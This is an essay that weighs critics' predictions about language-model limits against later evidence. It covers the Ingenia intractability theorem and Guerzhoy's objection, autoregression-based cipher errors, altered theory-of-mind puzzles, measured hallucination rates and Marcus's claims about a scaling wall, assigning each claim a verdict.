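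The claim that models cannot learn how an unfamiliar part of the world works by acting on it therefore gets none of the four verdicts yet. The blicket results come from models too old, from 2023 or earlier, to support a verdict of Held, and the mathematics of 2026 doesn't refute the claim. A fair test would let a current model choose its own experiments and compare it with children and adults doing the same. It would also need a new machine, because some models in the 2023 study named the team's published blicket articles as the source of their answers.

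## A proof that human-level learning is intractable: van Rooij and colleagues

Gopnik and her coauthors thought a different kind of machine might one day discover truths for itself. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that nobody can feasibly build a human-like mind by training a machine on human behaviour, whatever the training method. Iris van Rooij is a professor of computational cognitive science at Radboud University, and her five coauthors work in cognitive science, logic, computer science and philosophy. The paper appeared in a journal in September 2024, but the web developer Baldur Bjarnason (2023) had already quoted its conclusion in his online notes in August 2023.

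They accept that machine minds may be possible in principle, because thinking may be a kind of computation that some program could carry out. But they quote Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too, and they claim that finding the program would take an astronomical amount of time and data.

### Dr. Ingenia's task

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under much better conditions than any real developer. Ingenia can collect as many error-free examples as necessary, each pairing a situation with something a person did in it, and may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Ingenia must find a program, below some maximum length, that behaves like the people in the examples. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that such a program exists.

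They write each situation as a string of n zeros and ones and each behaviour as another string. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and a person might show any of 50 of them in a given situation, a program that chose at random would be right 5% of the time. Ingenia's program has to beat chance by at least 1/nᵈ, where d is some fixed number. If n is 100 and d is 2, the margin is 0.01 percentage points, so a score of 5.01% is enough. The learning method can also fail on most attempts, as long as its probability of success isn't vanishingly small.

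Van Rooij and colleagues made Ingenia's task this easy on purpose. Real engineers have worse data and want a program that does far better than chance, so if Ingenia can't succeed, they shouldn't be able to either.

### From a lamp to a mind

The proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which a machine has 100 switches and one lamp. A player can see whether the lamp comes on for as many random switch settings as she likes. She knows that either some short, fast program predicts the lamp correctly every time or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and she has to work out which.

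This is harder than it sounds. The two possibilities are very different, but there are far too many short programs to try them all. Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that learning programs from examples is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems, including many in scheduling and packing, that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

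Van Rooij and colleagues argue that if Ingenia could succeed, the player could solve her puzzle quickly:

1. Suppose Ingenia has a fast learning method that reaches the low bar.
2. The player gives this method her observations of the machine, labelling the switch settings "situations" and the lamp "behaviour".
3. The method returns a program, and she tests it on new switch settings.
4. She repeats this many times, since the method often fails, and keeps the program with the best score.
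5. If that program clearly beats 50%, the lamp is predictable. If it doesn't, the lamp almost certainly isn't, because otherwise the method would have found a better program.

Each step is fast, so the player would have a fast solution to a problem that is believed to have none. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Ingenia's method can't exist. The argument depends on the second step, which assumes that a method for learning human behaviour would also work on a lamp.

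Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system people build in the coming few decades is "astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind", so nobody should call human-level AI inevitable. They extend this conclusion to parts of the mind such as language, reasoning and perception. They describe existing systems as "decoys" and write that however much AI improves, "it will be off by light-years". In a news release that ScienceBlog published, van Rooij called the pursuit of human-level AI "a fool's errand".

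### Worst cases and typical cases

An NP-hardness proof is about a problem's hardest cases, and typical cases may be much easier. Dividing stones into two piles of equal weight, for example, is NP-hard if the weights can have any number of digits. With 60 stones, there are about 580 million billion ways to divide them, and checking them all at a billion per second would take 18 years.

Now suppose every stone weighs a whole number of kilograms, up to 100, so no pile of the 60 stones can weigh more than 6,000 kilograms. A program can go through the stones one at a time and keep a list of every pile weight possible so far. This takes at most 60 × 6,000 = 360,000 steps, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. The NP-hardness proof is still correct, but it doesn't apply when the weights are limited this way.

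In a larger example from mathematics, AI systems found proofs for dozens of open problems in 2026, even though deciding whether a statement has a proof below a given length is NP-hard. In June, the Computational Complexity blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) argued that AI and other advances had already brought most of the benefits people would expect from a fast method for all such problems.

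Complexity theory still has practical uses, though a forum post, *10 quick takes about AGI*, comes close to saying it has none for understanding the limits of AI. Encryption, for example, depends on problems that are hard in almost every case. A proof that human behaviour was hard to learn in this stronger sense would be a serious obstacle for AI developers.

### Guerzhoy's objection

Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof does not show this. Guerzhoy points out that van Rooij and colleagues use the same symbol, 𝒟, for two different sources of examples. When they introduce the problem, the examples come from people. In the proof, they come from any source that a fast program could generate, and the appendix requires the learning method to work "regardless of the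 distribution". A method that works on examples from people might fail on examples from the lamp, so the second step of the argument doesn't follow.

One possible source is a person who answers every yes-or-no question by putting it through a secret cipher. The rule is simple to follow, but an observer could watch thousands of answers without learning to predict the next one. The theorem shows that no fast method can learn from every source when sources like this are included. Guerzhoy says this is correct but has been well known since the 1980s. To reach their conclusion, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that ordinary human behaviour is this hard to learn. Guerzhoy thinks this is unlikely to be a small fix, because human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves, for example, have to follow the rules of chess.

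He also shows that the argument proves too much. Since it uses no facts about people, it would apply equally to any other task. For example, it would make it intractable to learn to sort pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is plainly easy to learn. It would also rule out learning to recognise the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, which a neural network did successfully in 2012.

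Van Rooij and colleagues say that their idealised problem is easier than the real one, so the real one must be at least as hard. Guerzhoy replies that they made it easier in some ways, such as by giving Ingenia perfect data, but harder by requiring a method that works for any data source. The result therefore doesn't show that the real problem is at least as hard.

A defender of the proof could argue that people can follow any procedure with pen and paper, including a cipher, so human behaviour must include some of the hard cases. Guerzhoy answers that if the examples include the written steps, the procedure may be easy to learn, as multiplication was for models trained on worked solutions. If the examples leave out the steps and the key, the task is artificial. People couldn't predict the answers either, so a machine that failed would be behaving like a person.

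Children are another problem for a broad reading of the theorem, because within a few years they learn to behave much like the people around them. If thinking is computation, then a child's inborn abilities and way of learning amount to a method, and Ingenia may use any method. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that children don't learn only from examples of behaviour, but then the theorem doesn't rule out machines that also learn in other ways. Guerzhoy makes the related point that a machine that would do badly on arbitrary data can do well on a particular kind if its built-in preferences suit that data, as networks that process neighbouring pixels together do with photographs.

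Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human-level learning is feasible. He thinks a repaired proof would need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has.

### Later exchanges

Guerzhoy's reply came out in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the original paper. Guerzhoy's workshop paper from the same year, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, added an argument from evolution. It argues that if a physical process can't feasibly produce beings with human-level language, then our own existence is extremely lucky, unless the hard problems are easier than most experts think. This is a weaker objection to van Rooij's theorem, because the theorem concerns learning from examples of human behaviour, which evolution didn't have.

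Van Rooij and Guest's June 2026 article, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, treats the theorem as established and doesn't discuss Guerzhoy's objection. They write that the sun will die before anyone creates human-level AI through machine learning. In a Radboud University press release, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij says that even with astronomical resources, AI systems "won't even be able to get close".

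Van Rooij and colleagues do narrow their claim, however. In a footnote to the preprint, they accept that AI may predict or mimic what people do on "well-circumscribed tasks", and say the theorem rules this out only across all domains at once. They also wrote in the preprint that AI "cannot possibly approximate" human behaviour in any reliable way, but changed this in the published version to say that it cannot "realistically" do so in a reliable way that covers all domains.

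They also argue that nobody can automate cognitive science. The argument relies partly on a 2021 analysis by Patricia Rich, de Haan, Wareham and van Rooij of how hard it is to work out a system's mental processes from its behaviour. Van Rooij and Guest accept that human scientists face the same problem, and say that scientists can only propose theories, often badly wrong ones, and analyse them carefully. If people can make progress this way, the theorem gives no reason why a program couldn't.

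Other cognitive scientists see AI's progress as an opportunity. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) argues that researchers can now build models that solve the problems minds face in everyday life, and then study how the models do it. Van Rooij and colleagues reject this approach, which they call "makeism", because they think anything researchers could build would be too unlike a mind to explain one.

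### Whether any machine could prove them wrong

One testable claim in van Rooij and colleagues' 2024 paper is that existing AI systems "fail to meet the low standard set in the Ingenia Theorem". A system meets that standard if it matches human behaviour slightly more often than chance.

Language models learn from examples much like Ingenia's, with a passage of human writing as the situation and the next word as the behaviour. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and people might plausibly use 5,000 of them after "The study found that", a random guess would be plausible 10% of the time. Even GPT-2 chooses a plausible next word far more often than that. Longer passages usually make the next word easier to predict, because the model has more context.

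Writing is only part of human behaviour, but a program that did well on written situations and guessed at random in all others would still beat chance overall, as long as writing made up more than a negligible share of the examples. Language models had therefore disproved the statement before the paper came out, and its verdict is Failed. The theorem is unaffected, since it only shows that no fast method can learn from every possible source.

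Van Rooij and colleagues' broader forecast, that no system built in the next few decades will be anything like a human mind, is Untestable as stated because they give a rough date but don't say what test a system would have to pass. They write that anyone who thinks an AI is very human-like is "not testing it critically enough". A system could therefore behave like a person in every test so far and still not count against the forecast. The mathematical proofs of 2026 don't settle the question either, because a system can be better than people at mathematics without thinking like them.

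The theorem can't support the date in any case. It describes how the computation needed for learning grows as situations become more complex, but not how much any particular situation requires. It also shows only that the computation eventually outgrows every fixed power of n. Exponential growth would be much faster, and the usual reason for expecting it in such problems was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI's AI refuted in October 2026.

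Van Rooij and colleagues may still be right that today's models differ greatly from people. The best evidence comes from experiments, such as the test of Icelandic gender, which children seem to master from far less text than the models had.

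## Errors predicted from how models are trained: unlikely answers and altered puzzles

Van Rooij and colleagues tried to derive a limit on AI from a theorem about learning in general. Other cognitive scientists looked at the particular job that developers train language models to do, and asked which questions that training would make harder. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted that a model would make more mistakes when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. (Autoregression is the technical term for predicting each word from the ones before it.)

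They borrowed the method from biology. Clark's nutcracker stores thousands of seeds a year and has to find them months later, so it should have a better memory for places than the scrub jay, a relative that relies less on stored seeds. Experiments found that it does.

### Decoding a cipher by hand

In a shift cipher, the writer moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. People on internet forums use a shift of 13, called rot-13, to hide spoilers. To decode "pbqr", a reader counts back 13 places from each letter. P becomes C, and B becomes O because the count continues from Z after reaching A. Q becomes D and R becomes E, so the word is "code".

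Suppose the whole message decodes to "Well, if they don't code, so be it." Most people would expect "come" instead of "code", and the two words differ by one letter in rot-13 ("pbzr" and "pbqr"). Anyone who follows the rule will still write "code", because the rule doesn't depend on how likely the sentence is.

A system trained to predict text is in a different position. McCoy and colleagues describe its task with Bayes' rule:

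P(answer | coded text) ∝ P(coded text | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the coded letters, and the second measures how likely the answer is as English. If the model has learned the cipher perfectly, the first factor is zero for every answer but one, and the second makes no difference. If it has learned it imperfectly, several answers remain possible, and those that are more likely as English have an advantage.

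Suppose that "come" is 1,000 times as likely as "code" in this sentence, and that a model that misreads a letter is equally likely to mistake it for any of the other 25.

| Share of letters the model reads correctly | Probability of "code" (correct) | Probability of "come" |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 99.9% | 96% | 4% |
| 99% | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 18% | 82% |

A model's bias towards likely text should therefore weaken as the model gets better at the rule, but disappear only when it has mastered the rule. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a network's errors should look as if it calculated these two factors separately, not that it actually does so.

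### GPT-4 on likely and unlikely answers

They tested this on the June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They took 100 sentences from an online news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made a second set by replacing some of the words with unlikely ones that kept the sentence grammatical ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), and a third by shuffling the words of the second. They then encoded all the sentences in rot-13 and asked the models to decode them.

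GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly but only 13% of the shuffled ones. In another test, McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each ordinary sentence, as in the example with "code". Both models wrote the likely word more often than the correct one. GPT-4 turned "a bridge of their owl" into "a bridge of their own" and "a very beige responsibility" into "a very big responsibility". These errors are better evidence for the theory than the low score on shuffled sentences, because the theory predicted which wrong answers the models would give.

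On ciphers with a shift of 10, which is rare online, GPT-4's answers were often almost unrelated to the message. For example, it decoded a sentence about a doctor of humanities as the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". The Bayesian account explains this too, since a model that can infer very little from the letters can rely only on how likely the text is.

McCoy and colleagues also predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on common ones that are just as simple. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on tests of both predictions.

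| Task | Likely answer or common version | Unlikely answer or rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse a list of words | 97% (gives an ordinary sentence) | 53% (gives a shuffled one) |
| Form an acronym | 76% (from first letters) | 3% (from second letters) |
| Apply a formula | 33% (× 9/5, + 32) | 0% (× 7/5, + 31) |
| Sort words | 80% (alphabetical order) | 32% (reverse order) |
| Sort numbers | 82% (ascending) | 80% (descending) |

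The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The last two rows are a control. In a large collection of web text, "alphabetical order" appears about 150 times as often as "reverse alphabetical order", while "descending order" appears only about 1.5 times as often as "ascending order". If sorting backwards were simply harder, GPT-4 should also have done worse at sorting numbers backwards.

Reading tokens instead of letters doesn't fully explain GPT-4's trouble with ciphers and acronyms. It spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly, and it decoded ordinary sentences much better than altered ones, even though the replacement words had the same length in tokens as the originals. A more serious gap is that McCoy and colleagues didn't give people the same tests. They suspect that people would also change "owl" to "own", but would be much less affected by likelihood overall.

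### Does the effect survive in reasoning models?

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran some of the same tests on it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*.

o1 nearly closed the gap between common and rare tasks. On acronyms, for example, it scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters. Near-perfect scores could hide a remaining difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 was again better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. It was also better at shift ciphers with a shift of 13 than with the rarer shift of 12, except when the answers were ordinary sentences.

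Unlikely answers remained difficult for o1. Its accuracy on the cipher fell from 92% for the most likely answers to 47% for the least likely. This 45-point gap is larger than GPT-4's 38-point gap, although o1 was far more accurate on both the most and least likely answers. It also wrote more working for unlikely answers and, on some tasks, for rare versions of the task, even when it got nearly all of them right. Researchers can therefore use the length of the working to look for the effect in models that no longer make mistakes.

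There is little evidence on later models. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tests a method of writing better prompts and finds that it helps most with the less common shifts, which suggests that models still had the most trouble there. The reasoning models it tested included o3-mini, from early 2025. But the paper did not compare likely and unlikely answers, and nobody seems to have published that comparison for the strongest models of 2026. A model that can run code could avoid the problem with a one-line program, as McCoy and colleagues suggested.

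The verdict is Held as of late 2024. McCoy and colleagues' prediction came true for a model that didn't exist when they made it, and whose training might have been expected to remove the effect. Someone could test in an afternoon whether it still holds.

### What does Sam think is in the bag?

The other prediction concerns theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people believe. Psychologists usually test it in children with a false-belief story. Sally hides a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, even though the child knows the marble is in the box.

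In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 could solve such stories about as well as nine-year-olds. In one of them, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn that is labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. Asked to continue "She believes that the bag is full of", GPT-3.5 gave the correct answer, "chocolate", a probability of 99%. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged spontaneously in language models.

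In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman changed the story so that Sam should no longer be fooled.

| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's probability for "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| The bag is made of transparent plastic | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend, whom Sam believes, has told her it holds popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

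The right answer is now popcorn in every row. In a version of the Sally story about a cat, Ullman asked about Mark, who had moved the cat from the basket to the box. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark thinks the cat is in the basket. Ullman suspected that its training data contained so many of these stories that the model had learned to give the place where the object isn't, whoever the question was about. This is the same kind of error as "own" for "owl", because the model follows familiar text instead of the details of the case.

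GPT-3.5 was also sensitive to irrelevant details. Ullman first reported that, for the transparent bag, the model got a second question wrong, about which food Sam loves eating. He later found that it did so only because he had accidentally typed two spaces before one of the sentences. With a single space, it favoured the correct answer, popcorn, by 58% to 36%.

*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) quotes Kosinski's reply that Ullman had taken only two of his 40 tasks and written eight new scenarios from them. Ullman's answer, in effect, is that failures should count for more than the average. A machine that gets a hundred small multiplications right but fails completely at 213 × 261 has not learned to multiply, even though it scores above 99%. Eight chosen stories can show that an ability isn't general, but not how often it fails. Kosinski's later results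 are harder to dismiss, because a model also had to get matching stories with true beliefs right before he counted a task as solved. By that standard, he reported in 2024, GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, which he compared to the performance of six-year-olds.

### Newer models on altered stories

Ullman expected later models to pass his altered puzzles, partly because publishing them would put them in the training data. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) therefore uses new stories written on the same principles. For example, Sam's bag became a see-through shoe box full of toys, and the cat became a flower. The table adds up the scores, which include half marks for partly correct answers.

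| Model | Five of the alterations (out of 10) | Transparent containers and "on" instead of "in" (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 10 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9 | 0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 1 |
| Claude, without reasoning | 7 | 0 |

The models had almost solved most of the alterations, and reasoning helped Claude, but nearly all of them failed two versions of the moved-object story. In one, somebody moves Adu's flower from a transparent bag to an aquarium, and in the other, from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase. In both, Adu should see the flower as soon as he comes back. Claude called the chest version "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest.

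De Haan and colleagues suggest that people solve these two by picturing the room, which a model can't easily do. The wording of the stories may also have contributed to the zeros. Unlike Ullman's version with "on", they say that Adu enters the room but not that he looks around, so a reader could reasonably take the question to be about the moment he walks in. This makes the zeros weaker evidence than they appear.

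An earlier experiment suggests another cause. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-bag story step by step and concluded that models often failed because they didn't infer that someone who sees a transparent container also recognises what is in it. The new results fit this explanation. The models did well on the shoe-box story, which states that "you can see what is inside", while the aquarium story leaves the reader to work that out. If Pi and colleagues are right, at least some of the failures are gaps in common sense about seeing, not in reasoning about beliefs.

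Other tests show that reasoning models can give the famous answer too often. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a set of reworded stories on which OpenAI's o1-preview got 100% right when the character's belief was false, but 36% when it was true. A program that always named the place where the character had left the object would score 100% on false beliefs and 0% on true ones. GPT-4o, an ordinary chatbot, had the opposite pattern, scoring 38.5% on false beliefs and 80.5% on true ones. Higher reasoning effort didn't reliably help, as o1's score on true beliefs rose from 37% to 49%, but o3-mini's fell from 65.5% to 28.5%.

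GPT-4o also did poorly on harder stories. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which a program generated stories with many entrances, exits, conversations and moved objects. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% on the stories selected to be difficult. That figure describes the worst cases, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

A game avoids the problem of familiar stories because the player has to act on a guess about the opponent instead of describing it. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play repeated rounds of rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned about the player at three depths. They replaced the three moves with letters to keep the models from relying on what people write about the game. GPT-5 adapted to each opponent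 and did better than the 184 human players. The people had only three seconds for each move, but GPT-5's result is still hard to explain as memory of a familiar story like the Sally-Anne test.

The verdict on Ullman's alterations is Narrowed. Changes that broke GPT-3.5 in 2023 mostly don't break the models of 2025, and flaws in the stories may partly explain the two that still do. His broader position, that a machine could pass every such test and still lack theory of mind, is Untestable by behaviour alone. But he thinks how a system reaches its answers also matters, and researchers can study that. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* reports that models build their answers from general-purpose parts, including one that detects when two versions of a situation differ. In people, however, one brain region responds much more to false beliefs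 than to out-of-date photographs or maps. Whether the models' method counts as theory of mind depends on the definition.

### Editing famous puzzles

Ullman's method can be applied to any well-known problem. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a test in which people made a small edit to a famous logic puzzle so that the solution became trivial, then checked whether models still gave the old answer. One puzzle, about which locker doors end up open, normally takes some number theory. Google's Gemini answered 10 both to the original and to an edited version that needed no number theory.

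This is good evidence that the model had matched the question to a familiar one, but a poor guide to how often that happens, because the instructions told people to look for edits that fooled large models. Marcus and Davis's list for GPT-3 had the same bias. To estimate the rate fairly, researchers could edit puzzles without consulting a model first, then compare its scores on the originals and the edits.

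### Harder, not impossible

McCoy and colleagues' predictions have the form "for LLMs, X is harder than Y", and they write that they are not arguing that models are incapable of the tasks. One correctly decoded sentence therefore doesn't refute their predictions, whereas one correct sum was enough to refute Bender and Koller's claim about "any pure LM". Refuting them would take a fair comparison of many likely and unlikely answers that found no difference in accuracy or in the amount of working.

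They also predicted that the likelihood of the answer would matter more than the likelihood of the question, because a model uses the answer's likelihood whenever it is unsure, while the question's likelihood matters only where the model needs experience with those particular words. When GPT-4 decoded sentences, its accuracy fell from 51% to 13% if the answer was unlikely. When it encoded sentences instead, so that the unlikely text was in the question, its accuracy fell from 21% to 11%. GPT-3.5 showed no clear effect of the question's likelihood.

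One weakness of the predictions is that McCoy and colleagues gave no figure for how large any gap should be or how fast it should shrink as models improve. They also wrote that any setting with the predicted difference supports their claim, even if models get everything right in other settings, which makes the claim easier to confirm than it should be. The claim also doesn't predict whether a future model will decode ciphers perfectly.

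Because models tend to favor likely wording, someone who asks one to copy out an unusual quotation should check whether it has replaced an odd word with an ordinary one. In 2023, at least, asking the model how difficult the task was wouldn't have helped. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the difficulty of 15 questions it had just answered wrongly, on a scale from 1 to 10, and it rated all of them 1.

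## Hallucination, scaling and Marcus's dated bets

McCoy and colleagues predicted which mistakes language models would make, but not how long the mistakes would last. Marcus has given dates for many of his predictions and bet money on a few, so his record is easier to check than most critics'. Much of it concerns whether models will stop inventing facts, whether making them larger will keep improving them, and how soon a machine will match people at a wide range of tasks.

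### Inventing facts

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Marcus traces his concern about hallucination to his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, where he argued that the neural networks of the time had no separate record for each individual they learned about. A network stores everything in the same set of connections, so a fact about one person can spread to people who resemble her. In his example, his aunt Esther wins the lottery, and the network wrongly generalizes the win to people like her. A database wouldn't make this mistake because it has a separate entry for each person.

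If that is right, hallucination comes from the design of the network, and more training text won't remove it. In March 2024 Marcus forecast that the year would bring no robust solution to hallucination. At the end of that year, he wrote with "high confidence" in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that hallucinations would continue to "haunt generative AI". In September 2026, in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, he still gave not making things up as an example of what smart people can usually do and machines struggle with.

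The testing firm Artificial Analysis has measured hallucination since November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes the original test, which had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics and let models decline to answer. The firm's hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model doesn't get right that it answers wrongly, rather than declining or giving a partial answer. A rate of 59% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it didn't get right, not that 59% of its answers were false.

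| Model | Date of result | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 88% |
| Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 48% |
| Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 26% to 28% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | early 2026 | about 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 | October 2026 | about 69% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 11% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |
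| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 59% |

The Gemini 3 Pro figure comes from Artificial Analysis (2025). The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* is the source for its successor, and reported a fall of 38 points. The Claude Fable 5.1 figure is derived from two other scores in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The firm removed the easiest questions in October 2026, so the older and newer rates are not strictly comparable. Even so, the rates vary far more between companies than they would if models were improving steadily.

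Artificial Analysis blames the way developers test models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, so a model that is only 10% sure still gains by guessing. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points on average, and the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. On this account, training at least partly encourages guessing, and different training could discourage it.

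A model can get a low hallucination rate by declining to answer, and a program that declined every question would score 0%. In September 2026 the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Gemini 4 Argon's caution may also reduce the number of questions it gets right. Artificial Analysis publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Argon wasn't in the top three, and the third-best model scored 46, so Argon scored at most 46. Since its hallucination rate was 4%, it got fewer than half the questions right.

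Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and declined or partly answered the rest. When it committed to an answer, it was right about 93% of the time. Claude Fable 5.1 got more questions right, 68%, but got about 22% wrong, so its answers were right only about 76% of the time.

Carbon's results count against the idea that a network can't distinguish what it knows from what merely sounds plausible, but they don't show that anyone has solved the problem. Carbon still gave a wrong answer to about one question in twenty, and the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic usually guessed when they didn't know. Small error rates also add up in long documents. If a model invents 1% of its citations, a legal brief with 30 citations has a 26% chance of containing at least one that doesn't exist.

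Marcus's forecasts that hallucination would persist are rated Held. Argon's 4% rate counts against his explanation more than against his forecasts, because it suggests that training can greatly reduce the guessing. The evidence would be stronger if Argon had also answered as many questions correctly as its rivals.

### Whether deep learning hit a wall

Marcus had warned about the limits of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, well before ChatGPT. In 2018 he wrote in *Deep Learning* that the method "may well be approaching a wall", and said he had anticipated this in 2012. In March 2022, after the release of GPT-2 and GPT-3, he returned to the idea in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay for the magazine Nautilus that became his best-known article.

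It mainly argued against the belief that developers could reach human-level AI by scaling. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his collaborators at OpenAI had found that a model's error in predicting the next word falls smoothly with scaling. Marcus objected that predicting words is not the same as comprehension, so progress on one needn't bring progress on the other. He also pointed out that these "scaling laws" were only observations, like Moore's law about computer chips, and might stop holding.

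He then wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits". He cited work by DeepMind and others on models larger than GPT-3, in which scaling had begun to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He proposed combining neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols. As evidence, he described a 2021 contest at NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon every time, in which a program built from symbolic rules beat the best neural network by about three to one.

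OpenAI released GPT-4 a year later. Its prediction error matched the company's forecast, so the scaling law had held for at least one more generation. GPT-4 was also much better at reasoning and common sense, two of the measures on which Marcus thought scaling was faltering. On Yiu and colleagues' test of improvising tools, for example, it did nearly as well as the children, whereas a slightly older OpenAI model had done worse than chance. Training on human feedback and images may have contributed to that gain, but such training is also deep learning.

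Marcus has a better case about the following two years. In January 2024 a prediction market gave a 76% chance that OpenAI would release GPT-5 before the end of the year, but it didn't. In February 2025 it released GPT-4.5, which used roughly ten times as much training computation as GPT-4. GPT-4.5 was generally better than GPT-4, but OpenAI's reasoning models beat it on many tasks. Marcus had already written at the end of 2024 that comments from industry insiders appeared to confirm his prediction that pure scaling would run out.

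Kaplan's scaling law predicts diminishing returns, so they don't show that the law has failed. Surprise falls roughly in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.05, so each tenfold increase in computation reduces surprise by only about 11%. The first tenfold increase might cost a developer a million dollars and the fourth a billion. Scaling can therefore become too expensive even though more computation would still reduce surprise.

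Developers found that reward training was a cheaper way to improve their models. R1-Zero's large gain on the AIME contest, for example, came without a larger network or more text. In a World Science Festival conversation with the physicist Brian Greene, Marcus said that most of the progress of the last couple of years had come "from other stuff" than scaling. He is right if a change of method doesn't count as scaling. But this doesn't support the title of his essay, since reasoning models are neural networks, and training them with rewards is deep learning. And if reward training mostly brings out abilities that models already learned from text prediction, scaling deserves more credit than Marcus gives it.

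His argument from NetHack has also weakened. He thought symbolic programs won because deep-learning systems "frequently stumble when confronted with novelty". In September 2026 OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model of that name scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that players must work out without instructions. On 96% of the levels, it used its actions more efficiently than OpenAI's human baseline. These games are much simpler than NetHack, but they are meant to test the ability Marcus said was missing.

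In March 2024, Marcus went through his own essay almost line by line in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, marked most of it "still true" and called it "right on the money". Some of its claims could hardly have turned out false in two years, such as his doubt that deep learning would be able to do everything. He said he would soften the title slightly, to make clear that progress in some directions doesn't mean progress in all of them. He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the range and flexibility of a human mind.

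That is a fair account of part of the essay, but it leaves out the claim that was easiest to check, that models were already running into limits on reasoning and common sense. Anyone could test that within a year or two. Nobody can show that scaling alone will never produce AGI, and the claim may never be tested because developers have stopped trying scaling alone. The verdict on the scaling-wall claim is Narrowed. The claim about deep learning in general was wrong, but a weaker claim survives, that making text predictors larger would not be enough and developers would need another method.

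### The offer to Musk and the bet with Brundage

In 2022 Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that AGI would probably arrive by 2029. Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it wouldn't. Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched the stake, and others joined in, bringing the pool to $500,000, but Musk didn't reply (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*). Marcus and Ernest Davis had chosen five tasks, and a machine would have to do at least three of them to count as AGI.

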